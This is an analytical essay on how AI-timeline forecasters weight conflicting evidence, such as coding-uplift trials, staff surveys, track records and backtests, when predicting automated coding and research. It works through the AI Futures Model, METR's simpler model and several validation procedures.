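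The AI Futures Model assumes that the automated share of coding tasks follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105% by default, so that it crosses 100% at some finite capability. If the curve levelled off at exactly 100%, some tasks would always be left for people. Lifland and colleagues reasonably consider that unrealistic, but today's uplift data don't show whether 105% is the right number. The full model's median uplift of 32x at the Automated Coder milestone and the 20x that Kokotajlo used in the simple model both depend on similar judgements.

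Readers had more doubts about revenue. A company can sell more AI services without getting much closer to replacing its programmers, and competition can hold revenue down while capability rises. One commenter thought much of the revenue in 2026 came from pilot projects and supplier-financed computing deals. AI Futures Project says revenue also depends on profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

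### How Kokotajlo arrived at 2x

Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x for current coding uplift draws on three of the sources described earlier. He treated METR's 1.04x as something like a lower bound, because developers had avoided the study or withheld tasks. He took the 4x from Anthropic's poll as evidence for a higher number. Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x covered all AI research labour, and Kokotajlo presumed that the figure for coding alone would be higher.

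The post gives no formula or weights, and the weights can't be recovered from the answer. An equally weighted geometric mean of the three figures is 1.92x. Ignoring METR and giving Greenblatt 81% and Anthropic 19% produces 2x, as does ignoring Greenblatt and splitting the weight almost equally between METR and Anthropic. These three weightings give about the same estimate today, but modellers using them would revise it very differently if, say, Anthropic withdrew its poll.

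Kokotajlo's reasoning is still better than any of those averages in one respect, because he considered which way the METR trial was biased and whether Greenblatt's number measured the right thing, and adjusted for both. His result is close to the 1.75x that the invented bias corrections gave earlier. It would be more useful if he had written his adjustments as numbers, as Turner and colleagues' assessors did. A critic could then dispute the correction for withheld tasks without disputing the whole estimate.

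Kokotajlo deferred to colleagues on the doubling time but not on the 2x. He lengthened the doubling time to 5 months because of doubts from Lifland and Greenblatt. Greenblatt also influenced the level of uplift, so if he is too sceptical about AI assistance in general, both inputs are wrong in the same direction. A simulation that draws them independently will not capture this shared error.

The survey trend compares a median of 1.25x among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code with a later geometric mean of 4x from a different poll. AI Futures Project argues that exaggeration affects the trend only if it grew over time, but a change in who answered matters too. If a poll like the later one would have found 1.5x at the start, uplift minus 1 would have grown sixfold instead of twelvefold, and the doubling time, before any correction for Mythos Preview, would be 2.7 months instead of two.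 But heavy users probably gain more than their colleagues, so the true starting figure may well have been lower than 1.25x, and growth faster.

The same new evidence can also affect the authors very differently. An unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research suggested that AI's research taste, its judgement about which experiments are worth running, was improving faster than they had thought. Lifland raised the relevant parameter from 2.1 to 2.3. The evaluation also influenced Brendan Halstead, who chose 2.69. Kokotajlo left his at 3 because it was already higher than the other two. That is a poor reason to ignore the evaluation, unless its own estimate is also close to 3.

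### Did the methods agree independently?

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave "basically the same answer, independently", which made him slightly more confident in his forecast. He said he had guessed the parameters before seeing the results and hadn't done the calculations in his head. The AI Futures Project acknowledges in its post that the authors may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", though they tried not to look at results while choosing parameters. Lifland, however, did look at the results of the simple uplift model before setting the uplift parameters.

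Choosing parameters before seeing the output prevents anyone from adjusting an input until the date looks right, but it doesn't make the methods independent. Kokotajlo chose the parameters for all three methods, and had already published a median of mid-2028 in April, when the model used only time horizon. He knew roughly what growth rates and thresholds would fit that date. An existing opinion could easily have affected the answer, particularly in the revenue method, where the authors set the growth rate below the observed one and guessed the threshold.

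The methods also share most of the simulation. They use the same forecasts of computing power and research staff, and the same present-day uplift. If computing power grows more slowly than the model assumes, all three dates will be too early.

The three methods' medians are close enough to be a little suspicious. Kokotajlo's uplift method gave a median wait of 14 months from August 2026, with an 80% range of three to 57 months. Three methods that uncertain would seldom produce such similar medians if their errors were unrelated. Shared inputs explain the agreement more easily than three separate successes do. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, the three methods would count as only 1.5 independent ones.

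A linear pool of three similar distributions is about as wide as each of them, so the mixture doesn't become more confident when the methods agree. Kokotajlo added the extra confidence afterwards by hand. He also moved the date one month earlier because of a fourth method, which compares actual progress with the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario he had also helped write. A better test would have one person set the parameters for time horizon, another for uplift and a third for revenue, without discussing them beforehand. The three estimates would still share the simulation, but they wouldn't all depend on one person's view of when the Automated Coder will arrive.

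### Doubts that the authors add by hand

The model's output isn't the authors' final forecast. Each of them adjusts it for considerations that the model leaves out, which produced these dates for the Automated Coder in August, assuming that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible:

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
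| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three people using the same model and much the same evidence had medians up to 26 months apart, and the dates by which they gave a 90% probability differed by up to 40 years. As in Epoch AI's timelines review, the forecast depends heavily on whose judgment is used. The project publishes the three forecasts side by side instead of pooling them, which shows the disagreement better. An equally weighted linear pool would have given about a two-thirds chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030.

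Most adjustments for doubt about the model itself are made at this stage. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, and lowered them to 60% and 80%. Shafer's discounting would give roughly the same figures if it removed an eighth of the model's probability and the modeller then assigned that eighth to dates after 2035. This adjustment is the closest these forecasts come to using a belief function, though Halstead simply chose the new percentages.

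Lifland also lengthened the forecast to allow for unknown mistakes, citing past experience. An earlier model had put a similar but slightly stronger milestone in December 2028, while Lifland's own median was 2030. In August, Lifland thought 2030 had been the better estimate. But by November, Lifland and the other authors expected the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which made even the earlier model's date seem too late. An allowance for unknown errors should usually widen a forecast in both directions, but this one mostly made it later.

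### One report outweighs the mixture

That change came mainly from METR's report on the pace of progress at Anthropic. Less than three months after setting the August weights, Lifland and colleagues described it as the single biggest influence on their new forecasts. They also used several simpler extrapolations, which gave these dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
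| Extend staff's self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep the runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's report | February 2027 |

The self-reports give the latest date, although they are the evidence most likely to exaggerate uplift. They can overstate the current level of uplift without overstating how fast it is growing. This is even clearer in the fourth method, which gives December if the self-reports are accurate, but July if AI provided no meaningful automation a year earlier, because all the speedup would then have happened in twelve months. A modeller who discounts the self-reports as too optimistic may therefore get an earlier forecast.

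These methods are no more independent than the August ones. METR's report, the self-reports and the automation data all describe Anthropic, so if progress there was unusual for a few months, several of the extrapolations will carry the same error into 2027. The forecasters recognised part of the problem and looked for parameters and assumptions that could explain why the results had differed so much from their model's predictions.

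The blogger thezvi agreed with the direction of the change but worried that some people were overreacting, and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little under 50%. He also asked why forecasters had waited for METR before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal pace. He was objecting to the low credibility weight forecasters gave the companies' statements. Those who had given them more weight in the summer would have had less to change in November.

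METR doesn't sell AI and had reason to look for exaggeration, but it relied on access that Anthropic controlled, so its report wasn't a fully separate source. Someone who had given the companies' statements a weight of 0.2 might reasonably have raised that weight after METR broadly confirmed them. Counting the statements and the report as two independent pieces of evidence would overstate the evidence.

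### METR's simpler model

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa of METR published in February 2026, presents an alternative to the AI Futures Model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the larger model at the time. Kwa mainly criticized the larger model for being extremely sensitive to time horizon. One parameter, which controls whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubted that anyone could estimate this parameter well, because time horizon is too poorly defined, and suggested that even rough estimates of uplift would narrow the range.

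The August mixture partly addresses this criticism. With a hypothetical weight of 25% on time horizon, the troublesome parameter could move at most 25 percentage points of the total probability from early dates to late ones. It would still affect the 90% date a lot, but the median much less.

Kwa's model has two central equations:

growth of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

log odds of f = v × (log(C × S) − log E)

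S is the efficiency of AI software, L is human research labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of those tasks. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute to research, β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find, and v sets how quickly automation increases as AI improves.

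In Kwa's model, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI can do a fraction f of the tasks, the uplift is 1 / (1 − f). For example, if AI can do 37.5% of the tasks, people have 62.5% of the work left and finish 1.6 times as fast. Unlike the AI Futures Model, Kwa's model never reaches 100% automation. Kwa deliberately made this assumption and several others conservative.

Both models assume the same kind of growth in uplift. If uplift is 1 / (1 − f), then uplift minus 1 is f / (1 − f), which is the odds of f. The second equation makes those odds grow exponentially for as long as effective compute does, so uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, as it does in the three-parameter extrapolation. At the growth rates Kwa assumed for January 2026, fivefold a year for software and 2.6-fold for computing power, the range for v implies that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 to 14 months. Kokotajlo's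 5 months is at the fast end.

The table shows roughly why the forecasts differ. It starts from an uplift of 1.6x in January 2026 and holds the growth rate constant after that. It compares Kokotajlo's doubling time with the 9.2 months implied by the middle of Kwa's range for 1/v, and Kokotajlo's 20x target with the 100x that corresponds to 99% automation.

| Doubling time | 20x | 100x |
|---|---|---|
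| 5 months | February 2028 | February 2029 |
| 9.2 months | November 2029 | September 2031 |

The last date is about a year earlier than the full model's median, which Kwa gives as both mid-2032 and late 2032. The two targets also differ, since one is for coding and the other for all AI research, but the doubling time seems to explain more of the disagreement. Repeated measurements of uplift by the same method could settle it, but adding parameters to either model won't.

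Kwa set the ranges alone and didn't weight any sources. The note calls them "basically educated guesses", taken from other models and from asking around. One visible disagreement is over 1/v. Kwa used 1.5 to 4.2, while the METR researcher David Rein preferred 2.1 to 4.2. Kwa's range covers both views, but a different opinion about either limit would have widened the output only if Kwa had chosen to include it. The choice of range matters because 1/v and β have by far the largest effects on the date.

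The model gives every assumed range a triangular distribution. It has the same shape as a triangular fuzzy number, but its height is a probability density, so the model can draw random values from it. Fuzzy arithmetic would give more prominence to the combination of slow automation and quickly diminishing returns, which Kwa says is needed to delay 99% automation past 2036.

A triangular distribution also gives zero probability to values outside its limits. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026, which allows an uplift of 1.33x to 2x. METR's own trial results of 1.04x and 1.22x, published two weeks later, are below this range, and the 4x that Anthropic published in April is above it. Uplift in coding and uplift in research as a whole are different quantities, so these figures don't refute the range. But someone who gave some credibility to either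 source would want a distribution with longer tails.

### Models that leave the inputs to the reader

Neither of these models follows AI's effects through the wider economy and back into AI development. METR's note contrasts them on this point with GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025. In GATE, investment pays for computing power, which together with better algorithms allows AI to automate more tasks. Automation raises economic output, some of which pays for more computing power.

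Epoch AI supplies default values for GATE's inputs, and users of an online version can replace them. This is a good way to find out which assumptions matter, because a sceptic can enter a slower rate of algorithmic progress and see what changes. However, users have to weight conflicting estimates themselves. Someone who gives equal weight to the default and a rival estimate has to run the model with each and combine the results. Replacing one value with the other shifts the forecast without widening it, and entering their average raises the problem of averaging inputs before running the model.

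Anthropic took a similar approach in September 2026 with *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which models three scenarios for how AI could affect American growth, wages and unemployment up to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. According to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026), users can enter their own assumptions in an interactive tool, and Anthropic doesn't say which scenario is more likely.

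The researchers surveyed nearly 11,000 members of the public, and the median respondent's answers fitted the middle scenario, where output rises by 8% by 2030 and cognitive employment falls by 4%. Treating this as a forecast would give every respondent the same credibility weight, whatever they know about AI or economics. It would also hide the wide disagreement that Korinek and colleagues report among respondents. The survey is more valuable as a description of what people expect, which is how the paper uses it.

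The model has separate inputs for capability and adoption, so a modeller could make better use of experts by weighting them differently for each. NPR reports that AI experts tend to predict a faster spread of the technology and economists a slower one. AI researchers could get more weight on what the systems will be able to do, and economists more on how quickly firms will use them. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark expects AI to improve very fast but to enter the economy more slowly than people think. Averaging the AI experts' whole scenario with the economists' would not produce this combination.

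### Experts and their language-model stand-ins

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, relies on expert judgement more formally. Its cyber-risk models, from late 2025, divide an attack into steps and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. People in a Delphi study and language models prompted to act as experts provide the inputs by estimating what a given score on a cybersecurity benchmark would mean for each part of the attack. SaferAI fits distributions to these estimates and combines them by Monte Carlo simulation, so uncertainty about each step carries through to the estimated harm.

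The way such a simulation handles disagreement between experts can change the result considerably. Suppose an attack has three steps that must all succeed, and one expert gives each step an 80% chance while another gives each 40%. If the simulation picks one expert for a whole run, the attack has a 51% chance of success in half the runs and a 6% chance in the other half, for an average of 29%. If it picks an expert again at every step, only a quarter of the runs use the same expert throughout, and the average falls to 22%. The first method is right if one expert is generally too pessimistic about AI-assisted attacks, and the second is right if the experts' errors on different steps are unrelated.

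Language models make this kind of elicitation much less work, since a panel of people can't estimate dozens of inputs again whenever a new AI system comes out. Comparing the models' estimates with a human panel's, as SaferAI has done, is a sensible check on whether they can replace one. But the comparison measures how closely the models match the panel, not how accurate they are. If the human experts overestimate the danger, a language model that matches them perfectly will overestimate it too, and one that is closer to the truth will look worse.

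Ten simulated experts are also not ten independent sources if the same language model plays them all. A malware analyst, a bank's security chief and a former hacker played by one model share its training data and its mistakes. Their answers may differ because their instructions differ, which makes the spread look like independent disagreement. Averaging more of them reduces the variation between roles but not the model's own bias, so adding simulated experts shouldn't make the final estimate's range much narrower.

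## Testing whether the credibility weights deserve trust

Modellers can't check a forecast for 2050 until 2050, which is too late to learn whether the credibility weights behind it were any good. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the same problem with forecasts of human extinction, where feedback is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Jackson and colleagues list validation among the open problems of AI risk modelling. In the meantime, modellers have to test their weights on easier questions, past dates or simulated data, or against other people's judgement.

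### Beating a simple average

Credibility weights should at least produce more accurate forecasts than equal weights. But economists have found for decades that simple averages of forecasts often beat averages with carefully estimated weights. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, and Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis gave the standard explanation in 2009. The modeller has to estimate the weights from limited data, and errors in those estimates can reduce accuracy more than the right weights would improve it.

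Suppose two sources are unbiased and make independent errors, with a variance of 1 for the better source and 1.5 for the other. If the better source has weight w, then

average squared error = w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 1.5

The best w is 0.6. A modeller who doesn't know this can estimate it by scoring both sources on ten past questions and weighting each by the inverse of its average squared error. If the errors are normally distributed, the estimated w typically differs from 0.6 by about 0.15.

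| Weights | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Best possible (0.6 and 0.4) | 0.600 |
| Equal | 0.625 |
| Estimated from 10 questions | 0.654 |
| Estimated from 50 questions | 0.611 |
| Halfway between equal and the 10-question estimate | 0.621 |

Knowing the best weights would reduce the error by only 4% compared with equal weights. Estimated weights need about 23 questions to match equal weights, so ten questions are too few to get any of that gain.

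The last row shows the usual remedy, which is to shrink the estimated weights towards equality:

shrunk weight = λ × estimated weight + (1 − λ) / n

where n is the number of sources and λ is between 0 and 1. In this example, the best λ for ten questions is about 0.3, and anything below about 0.6 beats equal weights. A modeller won't know the best λ, but moving a little way from equality is fairly safe.

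Equal weights work poorly when the sources differ greatly in accuracy. With error variances of 1 and 9, equal weights give an average squared error of 2.5, while weights estimated from ten questions give 0.95. This fits the Classical Model's record in cross-validation, where some experts were very badly calibrated. It also fits the results of a contest between professional forecasters and AI bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the top ten bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 below. If the organisers chose the ten by their scores on the same questions, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of selection, but luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two teams.

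For coding uplift, the modeller should shrink the credibility weights towards equal weight for each independent source rather than each published figure, so that METR's two trial groups count as one source.

### AI forecasters' track records

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and the rest were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what then happened in AI:

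| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts overestimated progress in climate technology by more than the superforecasters did. A modeller who scored the groups on all the questions would give them nearly equal weights, while one who scored them on AI alone would favour the experts.

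How strongly to favour the experts depends on how many separate pieces of evidence the four AI questions provide. If the modeller starts with equal weights and multiplies each by the probabilities in the table, the experts end up with 65 times the superforecasters' weight, or 0.98 of the total. But a single surprise, that language models improved quickly, could explain most of the four results. If the four count as one question, the ratio falls to about 2.8 and the experts' weight to 0.74.

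The tournament also provided tougher benchmarks than equal weights. Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, which assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but it didn't beat the trend. Any weighting scheme for AI forecasts should therefore be tested against a trend line as well as a plain average.

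Newer results mostly show the same error. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026 it asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 at the start of the survey. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

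*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares more of the panel's forecasts with the outcomes. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July. Todd, a panel member who was more bullish than most, still predicted that AI would score only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It reached 94% by September. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and graded his own, but the errors are too large for that to matter much.

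A survey of 421 people for the website AI Digest went better. It asked them to forecast 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives these results:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real programming problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
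| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters were mainly AI Digest readers, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their forecasts were close on several benchmarks but far too low on revenue. Part of the revenue error arose because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure for OpenAI, but Epoch AI calculates that typical growth assumptions would have produced forecasts that were too low even with the correct figure.

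Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so a modeller who used these benchmark questions to set weights would learn almost nothing about which group to trust. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and disagree completely about what the scores mean for automating work. That disagreement determines their long-run forecasts, and benchmark questions don't test it.

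Experts disagree about how to interpret the run of underestimates. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports one view, that AI capabilities all move together, so the misses since 2022 amount to one large error that forecasters shouldn't assume they will repeat. Others think the standard technique, starting from a historical base rate and adjusting slightly, works badly for AI. That summer, top forecasters had given AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, and in September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that settled one, the Navier–Stokes problem. One such miss proves little, since 5% events do happen, but the first view becomes less convincing each year the error recurs.

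A track record can also reveal a bias worth correcting. Todd found that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that events they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months. A modeller could push the leaders' dates back instead of giving them a low weight. Todd also traces some of his own early misses to reading benchmark scores on the wrong scale. Progress is steadier on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. He had corrected this by the end of 2025, so his older forecasts make him look less reliable than he probably is now.

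### From short-run to long-run accuracy

Weights based on resolved questions help with distant forecasts only if people who are right about next year are more likely to be right about 2050. Results from the 2022 tournament can't yet show whether this is true. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks, including the risk from AI.

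The institute compared short-run accuracy with long-run opinions, because the long-run outcomes haven't happened yet. This result therefore doesn't show whether short-run skill carries over. If accurate and inaccurate forecasters hold much the same opinions, giving the accurate ones more weight barely changes the pooled forecast, whether or not they deserve it.

The choice between groups matters more than the choice between individuals. The tournament asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence by a given year. Hadshar reports medians for 2050 of 20.5% among superforecasters and 46% among AI experts. The linear pool is 39% with a weight of 0.74 on the experts and 45% with a weight of 0.98. But only five AI experts answered, and their better record on four benchmarks is weak evidence that they will forecast the next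 25 years better. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. Astral Codex Ten cites one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, which covered only human forecasters.

### Grading AI 2027

A detailed scenario can be graded against events as they happen. The AI Futures Project does this with *AI 2027*, and judged in August 2026 that reality was moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At a pace of 75%, AI takes 16 months to get as far as it does in 12 months of the scenario.

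The project calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75%, and Kokotajlo calculated that it would arrive in early 2028 at 60%. The same arithmetic gives about February 2027 at 90% and about September 2027 at 70%, so the range from 70% to 90% shifts the date by about half a year. The project acknowledged that this range depends on which metrics the grader includes and how it averages them.

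The metrics gave very different results. In the scenario, the largest AI company earned $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. But AI's contribution to the speed of software research lagged far behind schedule. Suppose, as an invented example, that revenue moves at 150% of the scenario's pace, benchmarks at 80% and research speed at 40%. The ordinary mean is 90%, the median 80% and the geometric mean 78%. Averaging the *time* each metric needs, which is the harmonic mean, gives 68%, and a grader could defend any of these results.

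The graders also wrote the scenario, and several of their decisions called for judgement. There is no agreed way to measure research speedup, so they compared their forecast with their own estimate. They have since lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start of the scenario, which accounts for part of the lag. Their largest error was in predicting how many Americans would name AI as a major problem, and they later wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. They also removed some older predictions from the grading and left out China's computing power for lack of data. None of this looks dishonest, and they reported the result that embarrassed them. They also listed failed predictions that a pace figure can't capture, such as the consolidation of Chinese AI projects under the government. But outside graders working from a fixed list of metrics would be more convincing.

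What the forecasters claimed also matters. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the team thought 2027 was one of the most likely years for AI to take off, or close to it. Kokotajlo's median had already moved later by publication. If a forecaster thinks 2027 is the most likely single year but leaves a lot of probability for later ones, events should usually move more slowly than the scenario. A pace of 75% is therefore only weak evidence against the team's actual forecasts. A wrong detail is also weak evidence, because Lifland says they knowingly included details that were each unlikely, to avoid a story in which nothing surprising happens.

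So far, the grades have mostly measured how well the scenario predicted the continuation of existing trends. Through the end of 2026, the scenario consists largely of AI getting better at coding and starting to speed up research, and the explosive feedback comes in 2027. A forecaster who rejected that feedback could have matched much of the early part by extending trend lines. A good grade also applies to the scenario as a whole, so it doesn't show which of the underlying studies and opinions deserved the weight they got.

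### Rerunning the model from an earlier date

In a backtest, the modeller removes all evidence dated after some past date, sets the weights by the usual rule, runs the model and compares its forecast with what happened. This tests the weighting rule itself, unlike a scenario's grade, and the modeller can repeat it with other rules.

Suppose the cut-off is the end of February 2026. The modeller has METR's combined trial result of 1.07x from late 2025 and the 2.52x that Anthropic's employees reported for Claude Opus 4.6, and tries to predict the 3.7x labour speedup implied by METR's November report. As before, the modeller treats that speedup as a coding uplift and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

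| Doubling time | Trial, projected to November | Staff survey, projected to November | Survey weight that gives 3.7x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 months, from Kwa's model of February 2026 | 1.2x | 4.0x | 0.9 |
| 5 months, Kokotajlo's estimate of August 2026 | 1.4x | 6.3x | 0.5 |

Only the first row is a fair backtest. Kokotajlo's doubling time relies on surveys that nobody had in February, and including it cuts the best weight for the staff survey almost in half. Leaks like this are hard to avoid because a modeller in December 2026 knows what happened during the year and may choose the sources, equations or cut-off with that in mind.

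One observation also can't determine the weight. In the first row, every survey weight above about 0.2 gives a result within METR's range of roughly 1.7x to 8x. The backtest is therefore evidence against ignoring the staff survey, but it does little to narrow the weight further.

Language models seem better suited to backtests, since developers can control what information they have. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes start-ups that give their bots snapshots of old data, change the instructions and rerun the same questions. But later information can leak in through a bot's training data or a search result, and a developer who reruns the same questions often enough will eventually find instructions that happen to suit those questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) notes that most claims that bots match the best humans relied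 on backtests, and that live tests had not reliably reproduced the results. A modeller should treat a good backtest as a reason to start a live test.

### Planting sources of known reliability

With simulated data, the modeller knows the true uplift and can check whether a weighting scheme identifies the good sources. Suppose the modeller simulates one trial and three surveys. On a log scale, the trial's error has a standard deviation of 0.3. Each survey's own error has a standard deviation of 0.1, which is also the error it states. In the first version of the simulation, all three surveys also share an error of 0.5 that none of them reports, and the second version leaves out this shared error.

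| Weighting scheme | Typical error, surveys share a hidden error | Typical error, no hidden error |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse variance, from stated errors | factor of 1.62 | factor of 1.06 |
| Equal weight for each figure | factor of 1.47 | factor of 1.09 |
| Half for the trial, half for the surveys together | factor of 1.34 | factor of 1.16 |
| Best possible weights | factor of 1.29 | factor of 1.06 |

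The ranking reverses between the two versions because it depends on the errors the modeller put in. A simulation therefore can't show which scheme suits the real evidence, but it can show how much worse each scheme does when its assumptions fail. Inverse variance is the best scheme in one version and the worst in the other, while splitting the weight between the trial and the surveys never does very badly in either. Planting sources with known errors also catches mistakes. If a scheme has plenty of data and still can't identify a source with ten times the error of the others, it has a bug or a bad formula.

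Games offer a middle ground between simulated numbers and the real world. Astral Codex Ten describes how the Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to test AI forecasters. Researchers can replay a game many times from the same saved position to see the range of outcomes. They could also ask forecasters about the next few turns and about the end of the game, then check whether weights based on the short-term answers improve the long-term forecasts. Those long-term forecasts would resolve in an afternoon, though nobody knows how well a result from Freeciv would carry over to forecasts about AI.

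### Dropping one source at a time

A modeller can also remove each source in turn, rerun the model and record the change. Take the three estimates behind Kokotajlo's 2x, combine them by an equally weighted geometric mean, and put the result into the three-parameter formula with a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20x:

| Estimates used | Combined uplift | Months to the Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
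| METR 1.04x, Greenblatt 1.7x, Anthropic 4x | 1.92x | 22 |
| Without METR | 2.61x | 18 |
| Without Greenblatt | 2.04x | 21 |
| Without Anthropic | 1.33x | 29 |

Anthropic's poll moves the forecast most, so it is the source most worth checking. Greenblatt's estimate has little effect, but only because it lies between the other two. If METR withdrew its trial, the forecast would depend heavily on Greenblatt's estimate.

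The test measures how far a source moves the forecast, but it can't measure reliability, because an excellent source and a terrible one may move the forecast equally far. It also misses duplicated evidence. If three surveys share an exaggeration, dropping one leaves the other two in the forecast. The modeller should therefore drop everything from the same origin together, such as all of Anthropic's staff surveys.

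Varying a source's weight is often more informative than removing the source. In Epoch AI's pool of five models, dropping biological anchors lowers the probability of transformative AI by 2050 from 29% to 11%, but no staff member gave that model a weight of zero. Lowering its weight from the average of 0.50 to 0.40, and scaling up the others to match, gives a probability of 25%. As with the regulator's choice of programme, a weight needs better evidence only if a plausible change in it would alter the decision.

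### Asking raters who can't see the estimates

People tend to find a study more convincing when they like its answer. To guard against this, the modeller can remove the estimate from each source, give several raters a description of its sample, method, date and funding, and have them assign weights separately. The spread among Epoch AI's raters shows how much colleagues can disagree even about well-documented models.

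One way to express agreement is

agreement = variance between sources / (variance between sources + variance between raters)

where the first variance measures how much the sources' true ratings differ, and the second how much raters differ about the same source. It is 1 if every rater gives each source the same score, and close to 0 if the scores depend only on who gave them. This is the kind of scale on which GRADE's criteria raised agreement from about 0.3 to about 0.7. The modeller should also run the model with each rater's weights, since a large disagreement about an unimportant source may not matter.

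Raters from another field, such as medical statisticians, would be easier to blind than people who remember the 4x estimate, though they might miss problems that a programmer would notice. To measure the bias directly, the modeller could invent a staff survey and tell a random half of the raters that it found 1.3x and the other half that it found 4x. If the average weight is 0.4 in the first group and 0.2 in the second, the raters are judging the survey partly by its result.

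Even raters who agree can share a prejudice, for instance that any randomised trial beats any survey, however old the trial's tools are.

### A procedure for modellers

None of these tests is enough alone, but most are cheap, and a modeller can combine them in a fixed order:

1. Define the parameter in writing, with its date and population. List every source with its original figure, every conversion or bias correction and the reason for it, and the trial, poll or person it came from.
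2. Have at least three raters score the sources without seeing the estimates. Keep each rater's scores as well as the average.
3. Choose the weighting rule and test it on planted sources, including some that share a hidden error. Shrink the weights towards equality between origins, and record λ.
4. Save the weights, the model's code and the date before looking at any forecast.
5. Run the model with the chosen weights, equal weights and each rater's weights, then without each origin in turn. Publish all the results.
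6. Write down what each source implies about things that will resolve in three, six and twelve months, as probabilities. Include different kinds of question, such as adoption, revenue and the next uplift study, and add a trend line and a no-change forecast as competitors.
7. Have someone else score the answers on the planned dates, using the metrics chosen at the start. Keep bad questions in the record with a note on what was wrong with them.
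8. Change the weights only by the written rule, or log the exception and the reason. Keep the old version.

The sixth step needs the most care for coding uplift. Someone who trusts METR's trial and someone who trusts Anthropic's poll should each predict the results of both a new trial and a new poll, and how many developers would refuse to work without AI. They might agree about the trial's result but disagree about the number of refusals, in which case that number would help show whose account of the bias was right.

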